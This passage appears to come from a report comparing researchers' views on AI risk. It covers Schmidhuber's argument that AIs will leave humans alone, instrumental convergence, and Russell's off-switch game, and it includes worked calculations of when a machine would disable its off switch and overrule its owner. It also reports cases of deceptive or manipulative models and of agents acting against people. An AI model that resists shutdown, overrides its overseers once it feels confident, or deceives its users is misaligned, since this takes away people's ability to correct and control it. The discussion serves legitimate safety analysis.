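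He doesn't think these models are enough. According to getAbstract's *Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2025), a summary of a later podcast interview, he values them for retrieving and presenting human knowledge but points out that they can't do a plumber's job. In October 2025 he lectured in Munich on what general AI still lacks, as announced in MCML's *What Is Still Missing for General AI?* (2025). In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, a technical note from September 2026, he writes that self-improving software has become practical but that full self-improvement will also require hardware that improves itself in the physical world. According to his biography in ICLR's *Invited Talk # 1* (2026), his goal since he was 15 has been to build an AI smarter than himself and then retire.

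The reasons Schmidhuber emphasizes have changed more than his forecast. In his 2017 interviews, he talked about shared goals and outer space. From 2023, he also relied heavily on commercial incentives and the comparison with nuclear weapons, probably because people had started asking about the next few years rather than the distant future.

### Curiosity that runs out

Schmidhuber told The Hindu that AIs will be fascinated by people "as long as they don't understand life and civilisation", but that in the long run they will be much more interested in other AIs. The headline, which describes AIs as "very interested in us", covers only the first half of that answer, so it seems to contradict his prediction that they will lose interest.

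This order follows from his technical work on artificial curiosity. In 1990 he described a pair of neural networks that work against each other. One network chooses actions and the other predicts the consequences. The first earns a reward whenever the second is wrong, so it seeks out whatever the second doesn't yet understand. This has a flaw, because a screen of random noise is always unpredictable and the agent might watch it forever. His later versions reward progress in learning instead:

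reward = prediction error before learning − prediction error after learning

The agent now gets no reward for studying noise, because its error never falls, or for studying a subject it fully understands, because there is no error left to remove. An agent whose error on human behaviour falls from 40% to 30% gets a large reward, but one whose error falls from 2% to 1.9% gets almost none and will do better to study something else. On this theory, an AI would be very interested in people at first and lose interest as it came to understand them.

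But Schmidhuber also predicted in the BBVA talk that AI scientists would always want to know how they had emerged from human civilization, though only specialist "AI historians" would care about the details. The description of the later podcast, *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), adds that superintelligent AI scientists will be fascinated by their origins and therefore motivated to protect life.

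The step from fascination to protection is weak. Schmidhuber told The Hindu that parents let children explore the world but punish them when they burn ants with a lens. Those children are curious about the ants, and the ants survive only because their parents teach them a value that curiosity doesn't supply. An AI studying human civilization might also need only records, not living humans. If the protection depends on learning progress, it will end when the AI has nothing more to learn.

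### Shared goals

In *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 interview with the consulting firm BCG, Schmidhuber explained why AIs' interest would shift from humans to other AIs. He said that most beings are mostly interested in those similar to themselves, because these are the ones they can cooperate or compete with. Politicians are interested in other politicians, reporters in other reporters, and frogs in other frogs. He expects superintelligent AIs to be interested in other superintelligent AIs for the same reason.

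Schmidhuber used the same idea with The Hindu, saying that people should be afraid of someone when they "share goals and have to fight for it". In his view, this is why a man's worst enemy and best friend are both other people. He expects little reason for conflict between AIs and humans because they will have little in common.

Schmidhuber's claim that beings are interested mainly in their own kind is mostly right as a description of social life among animals. But a being can do a great deal of damage to things it pays no attention to, as drivers do to insects that hit their windscreens. Schmidhuber's own comparisons with ants and frogs illustrate this problem.

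### Ants and frogs by the numbers

Schmidhuber told BCG that people are smarter than ants but don't kill them for that reason. He added that all the ants on the planet still weigh about as much as all the humans, and that ants far outnumber humans.

The claim about weight was common at the time, having been popularized in the 1990s by the biologists Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson. *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2022) gives a better estimate, based on counts from hundreds of studies around the world. It puts the total at about 20 quadrillion ants, or roughly 2.5 million for every person. Together they contain about 12 million tonnes of carbon, about a fifth of the figure for humans. Schmidhuber was therefore right about the numbers but overstated the ants' weight by a factor of about five. The error doesn't weaken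 his argument much, since ants are plainly doing well.

The bigger problem is that the total doesn't measure what happens to particular ants. A builder pouring the foundations of a house may destroy every colony on the site without any hostility to ants, and the world total will hardly change. If an AI treated people the same way, it could destroy whole cities without wiping out humanity. People care about themselves and their families, so humanity's survival would be very little comfort to them.

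Even ants' survival as a group depends on features that humans lack. Ants are tiny, breed quickly, and belong to more than 14,000 known species that live almost everywhere on land. Humans are one species, and they need farmland, fresh water and a stable climate. Larger animals are a better comparison, because humans became much smarter than them and wanted the same land. According to the same *PNAS* paper, all the wild birds and mammals that remain together weigh less than the ants, and so less than a fifth as much as humans.

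Frogs are an even worse example. When The Hindu asked whether humans could go the way of the Neanderthals, Schmidhuber said no and pointed out that there are still lots of frogs. A global assessment published in *Nature* in 2023 found that about 41% of amphibian species are threatened with extinction. Almost nobody wants to exterminate frogs, but people drain and clear their habitats, and the animal trade has helped spread a fungal disease that kills them. Schmidhuber partly conceded this in the same answer, when he said that humans are responsible for "the accidental extermination of a lot of species".

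### The resources of outer space

His second reason for expecting AIs to leave people alone is that most of what AIs need is in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches the Earth, as he notes in TelecomTV's piece, and nearly all matter is outside what he calls the thin film of the biosphere. Robots tolerate space much better than humans. In the BBVA talk, he predicted that AIs would go there to build self-replicating robot factories and "even bigger AIs", then spread through the solar system and the galaxy. TelecomTV quotes him as expecting this expansion to begin this century and cover the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years.

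The figures are right, but people often don't get a resource from the place that has the most of it. About 97% of the world's water is in the sea, yet countries quarrel over rivers because river water is fresh and close by. The first very capable AIs will be on Earth, and so will the power stations, mines, chip factories and rockets they would need to leave it. Schmidhuber himself says robots can't yet play football as well as a twelve-year-old, so AIs would have to build a large industry here before they could build one on the asteroids. The dangerous period is therefore before they leave Earth, and the galaxy's resources don't make that period safer.

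### Buyers who choose good AI

For the near future, Schmidhuber sees "a tremendous bias" towards good AI because companies want to sell their products and people buy only what they think is good for them. In the BBVA talk, he estimated that 5% of AI research goes into better weapons and 95% into making human lives easier.

Customers punish a translation program that translates badly, but they can't easily punish a fault they can't see, such as a goal that appears only when the system has more power. The people who get hurt also may not be customers. Hugging Face, for example, had not bought the agents that attacked it in July 2026.

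A more serious problem is that the commercial argument applies only while AI is a product. Schmidhuber distinguishes AIs that are tools from AIs that set their own goals, and he thinks the second kind will become smarter. Buyers choose among tools, but an AI that sets its own goals and can get its own resources no longer needs a buyer. His critics worry most about what happens after that point.

### Many AIs instead of one ruler

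Schmidhuber thinks a single superintelligence that runs the world is unrealistic. He expects a great variety of AIs with different goals, competing and cooperating in what the 2025 podcast description calls "AI ecologies", partly because prices are falling. In *Interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber*, he calculates that a data centre worth $500 billion today will be worth $50 billion in five years and $5 billion in ten. He concludes that a few big companies will not control AI and that everyone will own some.

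This does make a single dictator less likely, but his own account of the competition in the 2011 *Q&A* is grim. Once someone publishes a practical recipe for self-improving AI, he wrote, many users will give their AIs many different goals, often in conflict with those of humans. Physics and the available resources will then determine which goals help an AI to multiply. He asked which values are good and answered that "The survivors will define this in hindsight". Such natural selection would favour AIs that take resources over those that leave them for others. Humans might survive this competition, but nothing in it protects them.

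Readers on LessWrong noticed two more problems. One said Schmidhuber hadn't drawn the obvious conclusion, which was not to publish such a recipe. Another said he contradicted himself by believing both that an AI might become vastly superhuman within days and that no single AI would dominate, because the first to improve that fast could have a decisive lead. Both beliefs can be true, but only if rivals are just days behind or a machine without factories and robots would take years to turn intelligence into power.

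### Hydrogen bombs

On MLST in 2023, he said that nuclear weapons, which have been around for some 60 years and could end civilization in two hours, worried him far more than AI. He repeated the point at the BBVA event when an audience member asked about malicious uses of AI. He said that drones that pick one face out of a crowd are worrying, but that a hydrogen bomb can destroy a city of ten million people in milliseconds.

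This is a good argument about today's weapons and a reasonable one about priorities. It fails as a reply to the fear of superintelligence, because one large danger doesn't make another smaller. It also depends on AI being further away than the bombs, but at the same event Schmidhuber told another questioner that AI superhuman at basically everything "can still take months, if not years". The dangers also overlap, since countries that fear a rival's AI could become more willing to use the bombs.

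### Instrumental convergence

The main objection to Schmidhuber is that an AI which doesn't care about people may still take what they need. It rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will seek the same means. Steve Omohundro described the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom gave it its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Imagine one AI that only wants to prove theorems and another that only wants to make steel. Bostrom listed five things that both would have reason to pursue:

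- Survival, because an AI that someone has switched off proves no theorems and makes no steel.
- Keeping the same goal, because if someone changes it, the future AI will work for something else.
- Greater intelligence, which helps with planning for either goal.
- Better technology, which gets more out of the same materials.
- Resources, such as energy, matter and computing power.

None of these requires hatred of humans, any other emotion, a survival instinct or a bad goal. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today’s AI architecture unsafe*, Russell points out that even a machine whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences has a reason to keep itself working, since it is useful to people only while it works. Bengio's warning about machines with "preservation goals", in The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*, is about the same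 tendency in systems that nobody has managed to make benevolent.

A small calculation shows why the tendency might be general. Suppose an agent can either accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes at random, its top choice will be among the nine in 90% of cases. With *n* outcomes available to an agent that stays on, the proportion is *n*/(*n* + 1), so the more options survival keeps open, the more goals favour survival. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves much more general results of this kind, but for ideal agents with randomly chosen goals. Companies don't choose goals at random, and real systems are not ideal planners, so we can't infer from the theorems how strong the tendency will be in practice.

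The worry for humans is side effects. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne describe how an AI might pursue a goal that requires destroying humanity, on purpose or by accident. An AI that covered farmland with solar panels or dammed rivers to cool its computers could starve people without considering them. It might also disable people who could switch it off, which would require some attention to them but no ill will.

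Schmidhuber can't easily reject instrumental convergence, because his forecast depends on it. He expects AIs with all kinds of goals to go into space because they will all want energy and matter. He also says people should fear those who share their goals and have to fight for them. An AI that wants to prove theorems doesn't share anyone's ultimate goals, but it needs electricity and land, which people also need and fight over, so by his own rule people have reason to fear it.

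His best reply is that a space-going civilization would lose almost nothing by sparing the Earth, so even a faint interest in its own origins might be enough to make it do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, answered this kind of argument in a 2024 essay. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, would be $77, and Yudkowsky pointed out that Arnault doesn't hand $77 to everyone who asks. People do give small sums to things they care about, so the comparison doesn't settle what a slightly interested AI would do, but it does show that losing little by sparing the Earth is not enough reason for an AI with no interest in it. Schmidhuber's argument therefore keeps people safe only if AIs retain some interest in them, which is nearly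 the opposite of his well-known prediction that AIs will lose interest in humans.

On MLST, Schmidhuber admitted that "there is no proof that we will be safe forever", and he supported research on alignment while doubting that people can fully control the goals of advanced AI. His strongest critics don't ask for proof either. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls such a proof probably impossible even in principle. They dispute how large the risk is and whether anyone can refuse to take it. Schmidhuber thinks nobody can, because there is no united humanity to decide, only "8 billion different opinions", and every great power fears that the others will go ahead. If he is right, a pause will fail, but that has no bearing on whether AI will leave people alone.

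## Russell's writings on losing control of AI

Schmidhuber admits that nobody can prove people will be safe from advanced AI, and he expects countries to build it anyway. Russell thinks developers should first have to provide something close to such a proof. He is the most worried of the four researchers and has the most detailed proposal for a machine that would stay under human control.

### From a textbook chapter to the Reith Lectures

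Russell and Norvig ended the first edition of their textbook, published in the mid-1990s, by asking what would happen if AI research succeeded. In an interview with Bomke (2026), *It's time to get rid of the CEO*, Russell recalled that the prospect didn't worry him then. AI that could do serious harm seemed very far away, and he assumed that researchers would find ways to prevent the harm once they could see it coming.

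Russell changed his mind during a sabbatical in Paris between 2012 and 2014. The field still had no plan for building AI that matched people in every respect, but he could see that one might emerge. He then began to work on how people could stay in control if it did.

In November 2014 Russell joined an argument on the website Edge. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, in *The Myth Of AI*, had compared belief in AI to a religion whose followers think they serve a deity when they really serve an elite. Russell (2014) replied in *Of myths and moonshine* that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, said in September 1933 that anyone who hoped to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day.

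Russell told the same story to the US Senate nine years later. The story shows that a great expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but it is poor evidence that any particular breakthrough is near. Physicists have worked on fusion power since the 1950s, but no commercial fusion plant exists.

The rest of the 2014 essay contains most of his later position. He wrote that the danger was machines becoming very good at making decisions, not machines becoming conscious. He added that their objectives might not match human values, and that a capable machine would protect itself and gather resources to achieve whatever objective it had. Two months later, according to Slashdot's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, he drafted an open letter calling for research on making AI "robust and beneficial".

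*Human Compatible* (2019) set out the whole argument for general readers. In 2021 Russell became the first computer scientist to give the Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual series by a leading thinker. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021), he planned to argue that people were losing control over AI just as it was gaining influence over their lives. The BBC scheduled the last of the four lectures, on keeping control of increasingly capable systems, for 22 December 2021 (UKRI's *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021)), eleven months before ChatGPT was released.

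### Machines that pursue the wrong objective

Russell starts from the definition of intelligence that most AI researchers use. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he explains that the more likely a machine's actions are to achieve its objectives, the more intelligent it is. People supply the objective, such as checkmate or a destination on a map, and the machine works out how to achieve it. Russell calls this the "standard model" of AI.

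Giving a machine a fixed objective works well for chess, because the rules define exactly what winning is. Outside games, people can't write down everything they care about. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and forgot about his food and his daughter. In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines people asking a machine to make the oceans less acidic. It finds a chemical reaction that does this quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

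In the 2014 essay, Russell gave a mathematical reason to expect such results. If an objective depends on only some of the things a machine controls, the machine will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose farms get 60 of a region's 100 units of water and a town gets the other 40. Someone asks a machine to maximize the harvest and forgets to mention the town. A machine that can redirect only 5 units leaves the town with 35. A more capable machine with the same flawed objective does serious damage, because it controls every valve and sends all 100 units to the farms as long as more water still helps the crops.

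By this reasoning, AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes smarter, contrary to the usual hope. A smarter machine would certainly understand that the town needs water, but under the standard model it has no reason to act on that knowledge, because the town isn't part of its objective.

Russell's main real-life example of how a simple objective can go wrong is social media. The programs that choose what each user sees are designed to maximize clicks. He told the Senate that they seem to do this partly by changing the users, since people with more extreme tastes are easier to predict. This account is plausible but not yet demonstrated. His evidence is theory and simulations, and he complained that the companies would not let outsiders run the large experiments that could test it.

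Russell doesn't blame the machines or the companies. *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, a summary on a socialist website, reports that he found it silly to blame corporations for maximizing profit, because "we're the ones who wrote the rules".

People often correct bad objectives. If the harvest machine cuts off the town, people will complain and someone will reprogram it. Russell's argument becomes a warning about extinction only if the machine has a reason to prevent the correction and is capable enough to do so. Instrumental convergence would give it a reason, but it is much less clear how capable the machine would have to be.

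### The gorilla comparison

*Human Compatible* also describes what Russell calls the gorilla problem. Millions of years ago, the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the line that led to humans. Gorillas are stronger than humans, but they now survive only where humans let them, because humans are more intelligent. Russell asks whether humans could keep their own power and independence alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. He made the same point using chimpanzees as his example in the full version of Bomke's interview, which Handelsblatt (2026) printed in German six days later. He said that if humans build systems more powerful than themselves and can't control them, humans will lose any say over their own existence.

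Gorillas are a better comparison than Schmidhuber's ants and frogs because they are large animals. Both gorilla species are critically endangered, even though hardly anyone hates gorillas and many people spend money to protect them. What happens to gorillas still depends on decisions they have no part in.

The gorilla comparison has one big gap, because gorillas did not design humans, while people will design the machines and can try to choose their objectives. This advantage depends on how well people can choose, so Russell also needs his argument about objectives. Sutton could accept the comparison and still disagree with Russell, because he doesn't think the older species is entitled to stay in charge.

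### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. *Human Compatible* proposes three principles instead:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences.
2. At first, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. It learns about them from what people do.

The second principle matters most for control, because a machine that is unsure of its objective may have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Without that uncertainty, Russell argues, an AI could resist shutdown even if nobody programmed it to want to survive, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This argument, a case of instrumental convergence, was his answer to researchers who had claimed that AI would never resist without such programming.

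Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this idea into mathematics. Pieter Abbeel and Russell were the other two authors. A robot is considering an action that is worth some amount *U* to a human. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but doesn't know *U*. It moves first and has three choices:

- It can act at once, for instance by disabling the switch and going ahead. The human gets *U*.
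- It can switch itself off. The human gets 0.
- It can tell the human what it wants to do and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which gives *U*, or switches it off, which gives 0.

A rational human lets the robot go ahead only if *U* is positive. The robot can therefore reason that if the human stops it, the action must have been bad, so stopping is what it wants too. The human's decision gives it free information. The authors write the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice as Δ, and for a rational human they prove that

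Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0) }

The first term is what the robot gains by waiting rather than switching itself off, and the second is what it gains by waiting rather than acting at once. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, both terms are positive and waiting is strictly better.

The proof depends on the human pressing the switch *because* the action is bad. If lightning switched the robot off at random, the robot would learn nothing about *U* from the shutdown and would do better to protect itself. In earlier work, from 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to adjust a machine's goals so that it would accept shutdown. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this approach could at best make the machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.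 The uncertain robot, by contrast, prefers to keep the switch working.

### One decision in numbers

Suppose a machine is about to book an expensive holiday for its owner. It thinks the booking is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Its three choices then have these expected values:

- Booking at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Letting her decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

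Asking her is worth 4 more than booking at once, because she will veto the bad holiday.

Real people make mistakes. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the holiday is good or bad. She now approves a good holiday with probability 0.6 × (1 − *e*) and a bad one with probability 0.4 × *e*, so asking is worth

6 × (1 − *e*) − 4 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

This is more than 2 only when *e* is below 0.4. If she answers by tossing a coin, asking is worth 1, so the machine should book without asking.

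The machine's confidence matters as much as her reliability. If it is certain that she will love the holiday, booking at once is worth 10 and asking is worth 10 × (1 − *e*), so asking gains nothing even if she never errs and is worse if she ever does. The table shows the results for intermediate levels of confidence when she errs 10% of the time.

| Machine's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Let the human decide |
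|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −9 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 60% | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 0 | 8.9 |

When the stakes are equal on both sides, a machine that favours an action should defer to the human only while its confidence that the action is right is lower than the human's rate of being right. If she is right 90% of the time, the machine should overrule her once it is more than 90% sure.

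Sometimes people would not want a machine to let its user switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. They also use a more realistic model of error, in which people make more mistakes when little is at stake. Under one setting of that model, a person would misjudge an action worth 10 about 12% of the time and an action worth 1 about 45% of the time. This pattern would be reassuring, since shutdown matters most when the stakes are high, but it is only an assumption, and people sometimes misjudge very important things. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions about error and belief typically unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any pattern of belief and irrationality.

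Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine as unsure as possible, because a machine that has no idea what its owner likes will propose useless holidays. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less useful, and that it lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from. A company that wants a capable product will therefore be tempted to make its machine too confident.

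### When the machine stops deferring

The best-known objection, which the table contains, is that a machine that keeps learning about people will become more confident and at some point stop deferring to them. Yudkowsky called a version of this the problem of fully updated deference. The machine will stop deferring even while uncertain if it has a better source of information than the person at the switch.

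Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this in their conclusion, noting that the human's decision is the robot's *only* source of information in their model. Suppose the holiday machine could instead disable the switch, read all its owner's old messages, and predict her preference with a 5% error rate. That would be worth 6 − 10 × 0.05 = 5.5. Asking her, with her 10% error rate, is worth 5, so the machine would disable the switch before reading the messages.

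One reply is that a machine that knows what people want will do it, so nobody will need to stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add in a footnote that such a machine may still lack a crucial fact. Its owner might know that her mother is ill and that she can't travel this month. A machine that understands its own ignorance would still have a reason to ask her. This is a good answer for near-future machines, but it is less reassuring about superintelligence, which would seldom need a human to tell it facts.

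The first reply also assumes that what the machine has learned is correct, and here the second objection does more damage. Suppose the designers left something out of the machine's model of human preferences, such as the owner's dislike of flying. The machine is 99% sure that the holiday is good when it is actually terrible. It sees her reach for the off switch. Since it thinks that people err 10% of the time, its confidence should fall, but only to

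0.99 × 0.1 / (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) ≈ 0.92

The machine still calculates that going ahead is worth about 8.3, so it disables the switch and treats her protest as a mistake. A machine that started at 60% would have fallen to 14% and stopped. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) makes this objection with worked examples in which programmers' errors remove the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey wants systems that still obey when most of their model is wrong, as long as one small, thoroughly checked part works.

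Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a wrong model to future work. They say designers must represent uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident machine will be hard to correct. This is right, but it requires designers to know how wrong they might be. The best defence of Russell's approach is to compare it with giving a machine a fixed objective, which is the extreme case of a wrong model because the machine gives no weight to any other objective. A machine that gives weight to many possible objectives will be correctable in more situations, though not all.

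Russell co-wrote *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game (2024)*, which identifies another weakness by dropping the assumption that the human knows everything relevant to the decision. Without that assumption, even a machine that helps a perfectly rational human will sometimes avoid shutdown. If the holiday machine detects that the last good hotel room is about to be taken and its owner is unaware of this, it may serve her better by not asking first. She benefits on average, but she can't easily tell this machine from one that ignores her for bad reasons, and she needs the off switch in case it is the second kind.

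The game therefore supports the claim that uncertainty gives a machine a reason to accept correction, but not the stronger claim that uncertain machines are safe. The reason weakens as the machine becomes more confident, as people become less reliable, or as the machine learns things that people don't know. The last two become more likely as machines improve.

The game also includes only one human. In November 2026 Russell told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that AI should remain uncertain about its goals and, when it lacks information, put humanity's interests before those of an individual user (Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026)). Russell's machine learns what each person wants, so it doesn't need the universal values that Sutton asked Patel about. But it needs a rule for when people want incompatible things, and choosing that rule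 is a political problem that more data about preferences won't solve.

### What language models changed

The standard model assumes that somebody specifies an objective, even if it's the wrong one. In Russell's view, language models made the problem worse, because people don't know what objectives these systems have. He explained why in his Senate testimony of July 2023.

An LLM learns to imitate human writing, and people usually choose their words to serve a larger goal, such as winning an argument, selling a product or persuading someone to marry them. Russell thinks it reasonable to expect that the LLM will pick up these goals as well. He compares this with the way a model learns separate languages from mixed text without being told which is which. Something in a conversation would then activate one of the goals, and the model would choose words that serve it. The goals need not be consistent,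 so the same model might persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax.

Russell's example was Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In February 2023 it told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Roose tried to change the subject to other things, including garden rakes, but Sydney kept coming back to love.

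This fits Russell's explanation, but it also fits a simpler one. Lovesick characters in novels keep returning to the subject too, so a program that only continues text plausibly might do the same without having any goal. Russell said only that LLMs *may* have acquired goals. In practice the difference could be small, because once a model can send emails and run programs, a good imitation of someone who wants power may do much the same things as a system that really wants it.

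Under Russell's third principle, machines also learn from human behaviour, but they treat it as evidence of what people want, which they then try to provide. An imitator copies the behaviour instead. Someone who watches a friend make coffee every morning might learn to bring her a cup, as Russell's machine would, or might start drinking coffee, as an imitator would. Russell told the Senate that human-like goals may be fine for a machine that pursues them on people's behalf, but that almost any personal goal would be a problem if a machine pursued it for itself.

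Chatbots are trained with a crude version of Russell's remedy. Companies ask people to rank a model's possible answers, then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. Russell calls this a special case of an assistance game, in which a machine helps a person whose preferences it has to learn. He thinks it gives little protection. Comparing such methods to a nuclear reactor, he said they "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently". In the ERR interview, he complained that chatbots learn to please their users and may tell them what they want to hear even when it is false. This is another example of the Midas problem, because people can approve of an answer that isn't good for them.

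By late 2026 Russell seemed more pessimistic about alignment. In October OpenAI scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive, and he commented, "I think it's about time". The headline of The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* attributes that view to him. This may not be a retreat from his own programme, because he has said for years that nobody can put a complete set of human goals into a machine, and in November he was still recommending machines that remain uncertain about those goals.

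### Whether scaling is enough

Russell's worry has never depended on believing that language models will soon become superintelligent. In early talk slides hosted by the Future of Life Institute, he noted that few researchers considered superintelligence imminent but that breakthroughs are hard to predict. The slides also contain a joke he has used for years, in which aliens email humanity to say they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity sends back an out-of-office reply. In 2023 he told the Senate that humanity was back in the office and had read the email.

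He also told the senators that LLMs were probably one component of AGI and that more data and computing power alone were unlikely to supply the rest. The models of the time had no memory beyond the text they were given, couldn't compute for long before answering, and failed at adding long numbers. He thought AI still needed a consistent internal model of the world, a way to accumulate knowledge, and the ability to plan over long periods.

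Much of this list is out of date. Today's models reason at length before they answer, and agents plan and carry out long tasks. Russell had warned the senators against complacency because many groups were already working on ways around the weaknesses.

Russell's general view of scaling has changed less. In March 2025 he told *New Scientist* that the huge investments in it had always seemed misplaced and that its benefits had levelled off. In January 2026 he told *Handelsblatt* that reasoning models are closer to AGI because they combine a language model with older methods for searching systematically through many possible steps, but that even these probably won't be enough. A month later he said on a podcast that the field was stuck in a "fundamentally impoverished" paradigm and had used scaling to hide its limits (Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026)). Sutton makes a similar complaint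 about language models, but the two want nearly opposite things from whatever comes next.

Russell told Handelsblatt that his gut feeling was a roughly 25% chance that the breakthroughs needed for AGI would arrive before the investment bubble burst, and a 75% chance that the bubble would burst first. He considers the arrival of AGI the worse outcome, because people would then have no way to control it.

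This 25% is only the first step in estimating the risk of extinction. For the second, Russell cites other people's figures, which he says run from 10% to 50% among people at AI companies. Multiplying the two gives between 2.5% and 12.5%, roughly the range of Carlsmith's estimates. Russell doesn't do this calculation, and it leaves out any breakthroughs that come after a crash. But it shows how someone can expect the AI boom to fail and still consider AI one of the greatest dangers.

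He also described how people could lose control without the machines rebelling. If AI can manage a company better than a person can, shareholders will replace their chief executive with AI because a competitor has already done so, and company after company will follow. This resembles the accumulative path to catastrophe. The off-switch game offers little help here, since the machines would not resist being shut down, but the people in charge of the switch could not use it without losing out to competitors.

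### Licences, red lines and locked chips

In his Senate testimony, Russell said that AI should follow the same principle as aircraft, medicines and nuclear power. Providers should have to show that a product is safe before they sell it, and if they can't, "so be it". Food safety experts had assured him that sandwiches were subject to far more rules than AI. His proposals included:

- licences for AI companies, and a register of hardware, software and perhaps large training runs;
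- a new federal agency that can write rules faster than Congress;
- a right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine;
- a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people;
- a duty on providers to build in a working way to terminate a system and all its copies.

It is hard to say what "safe" means for AI. Russell told Handelsblatt that an aircraft should not touch the ground unless the pilot wants it to, but that a general AI system can do harm in countless ways. He admitted to the Senate that nobody could yet write a rule that would exclude exactly the systems that pose an existential risk. He therefore proposes "red lines", things that no AI system may ever do, such as copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers, pretending to be human and helping terrorists to make biological weapons.

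Red lines don't meet the standard Russell sets. He told Handelsblatt that a rule is effective only if compliance necessarily reduces the risk to an acceptable level, and that for human extinction this level is presumably zero. A system could respect every red line and still be dangerous, as he conceded in 2023 when he called such requirements necessary but not sufficient. Their main value may be that they would force companies to do the research Russell wants. A company can't show that its system will never copy itself, for example, unless it understands the system well enough to predict its behavior.

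Russell has become more openly critical of governments. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that it was a total dereliction of duty for governments to let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). He believes that the heads of the main AI companies all want to disarm but can't do it alone, because their investors would replace them. Sutton and Schmidhuber also say that competition drives AI forward, but they conclude that nobody can stop it, while Russell concludes that governments have to step in. He told the Senate that governments had managed to agree on nuclear safety and on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

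In May 2026, Russell repeated the point as a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He testified that a "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity, according to ABC News. Musk owns a competing AI company, and his lawyers paid Russell $5,000 an hour, but this is not a reason to suspect the testimony because Russell had been saying similar things for years without Musk's money.

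Russell signed an open letter against AGI, but he doesn't describe his position as a call for a ban. He told Handelsblatt that the letter meant only that AGI should wait for a way to make it safe that convinces scientists and has broad public acceptance. For a company without such a method, this differs little from a ban in practice.

Rules for companies don't help much once anyone can download a powerful model. Russell told ERR that open-weight models, whose contents are public, could within a year become a threat comparable to handing weapons to billions of people, because users can remove the safeguards. His solution since 2023 has been to control the hardware. Software is almost impossible to police, but only a few factories in the world can make the most advanced chips, and each costs tens of billions of dollars. Manufacturers could build chips that run only programs with an approved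 signature or, better still, a mathematical proof of safety that the chip can check. Computers would then run only programs established as safe, instead of any program not identified as harmful, as they do today.

The proposal is more practical than it first sounds because chip production does have a bottleneck. But it would do nothing about the chips already in use, and no one can yet write the proof for a large language model. If the chips relied on signatures instead, whoever issued them would have enormous power over what everyone else can compute, and Sutton's complaint about centralized control would be a strong objection. Oak Lab's 20-watt mind, if it ever works, might not need the most advanced chips.

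Russell also told ERR that AI agents need a universal shutdown mechanism, though he admitted that it would be hard to build. It would use a cryptographic code that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or escape by copying itself. The robot described in 2016 leaves its off switch alone because it is designed to learn what the human thinks. The code is meant for machines without that goal. After a year in which Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) reported that agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had "already crossed the line", Russell evidently thinks people need protection from such machines as well.

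## Mitchell's and Jordan's doubts about superintelligence

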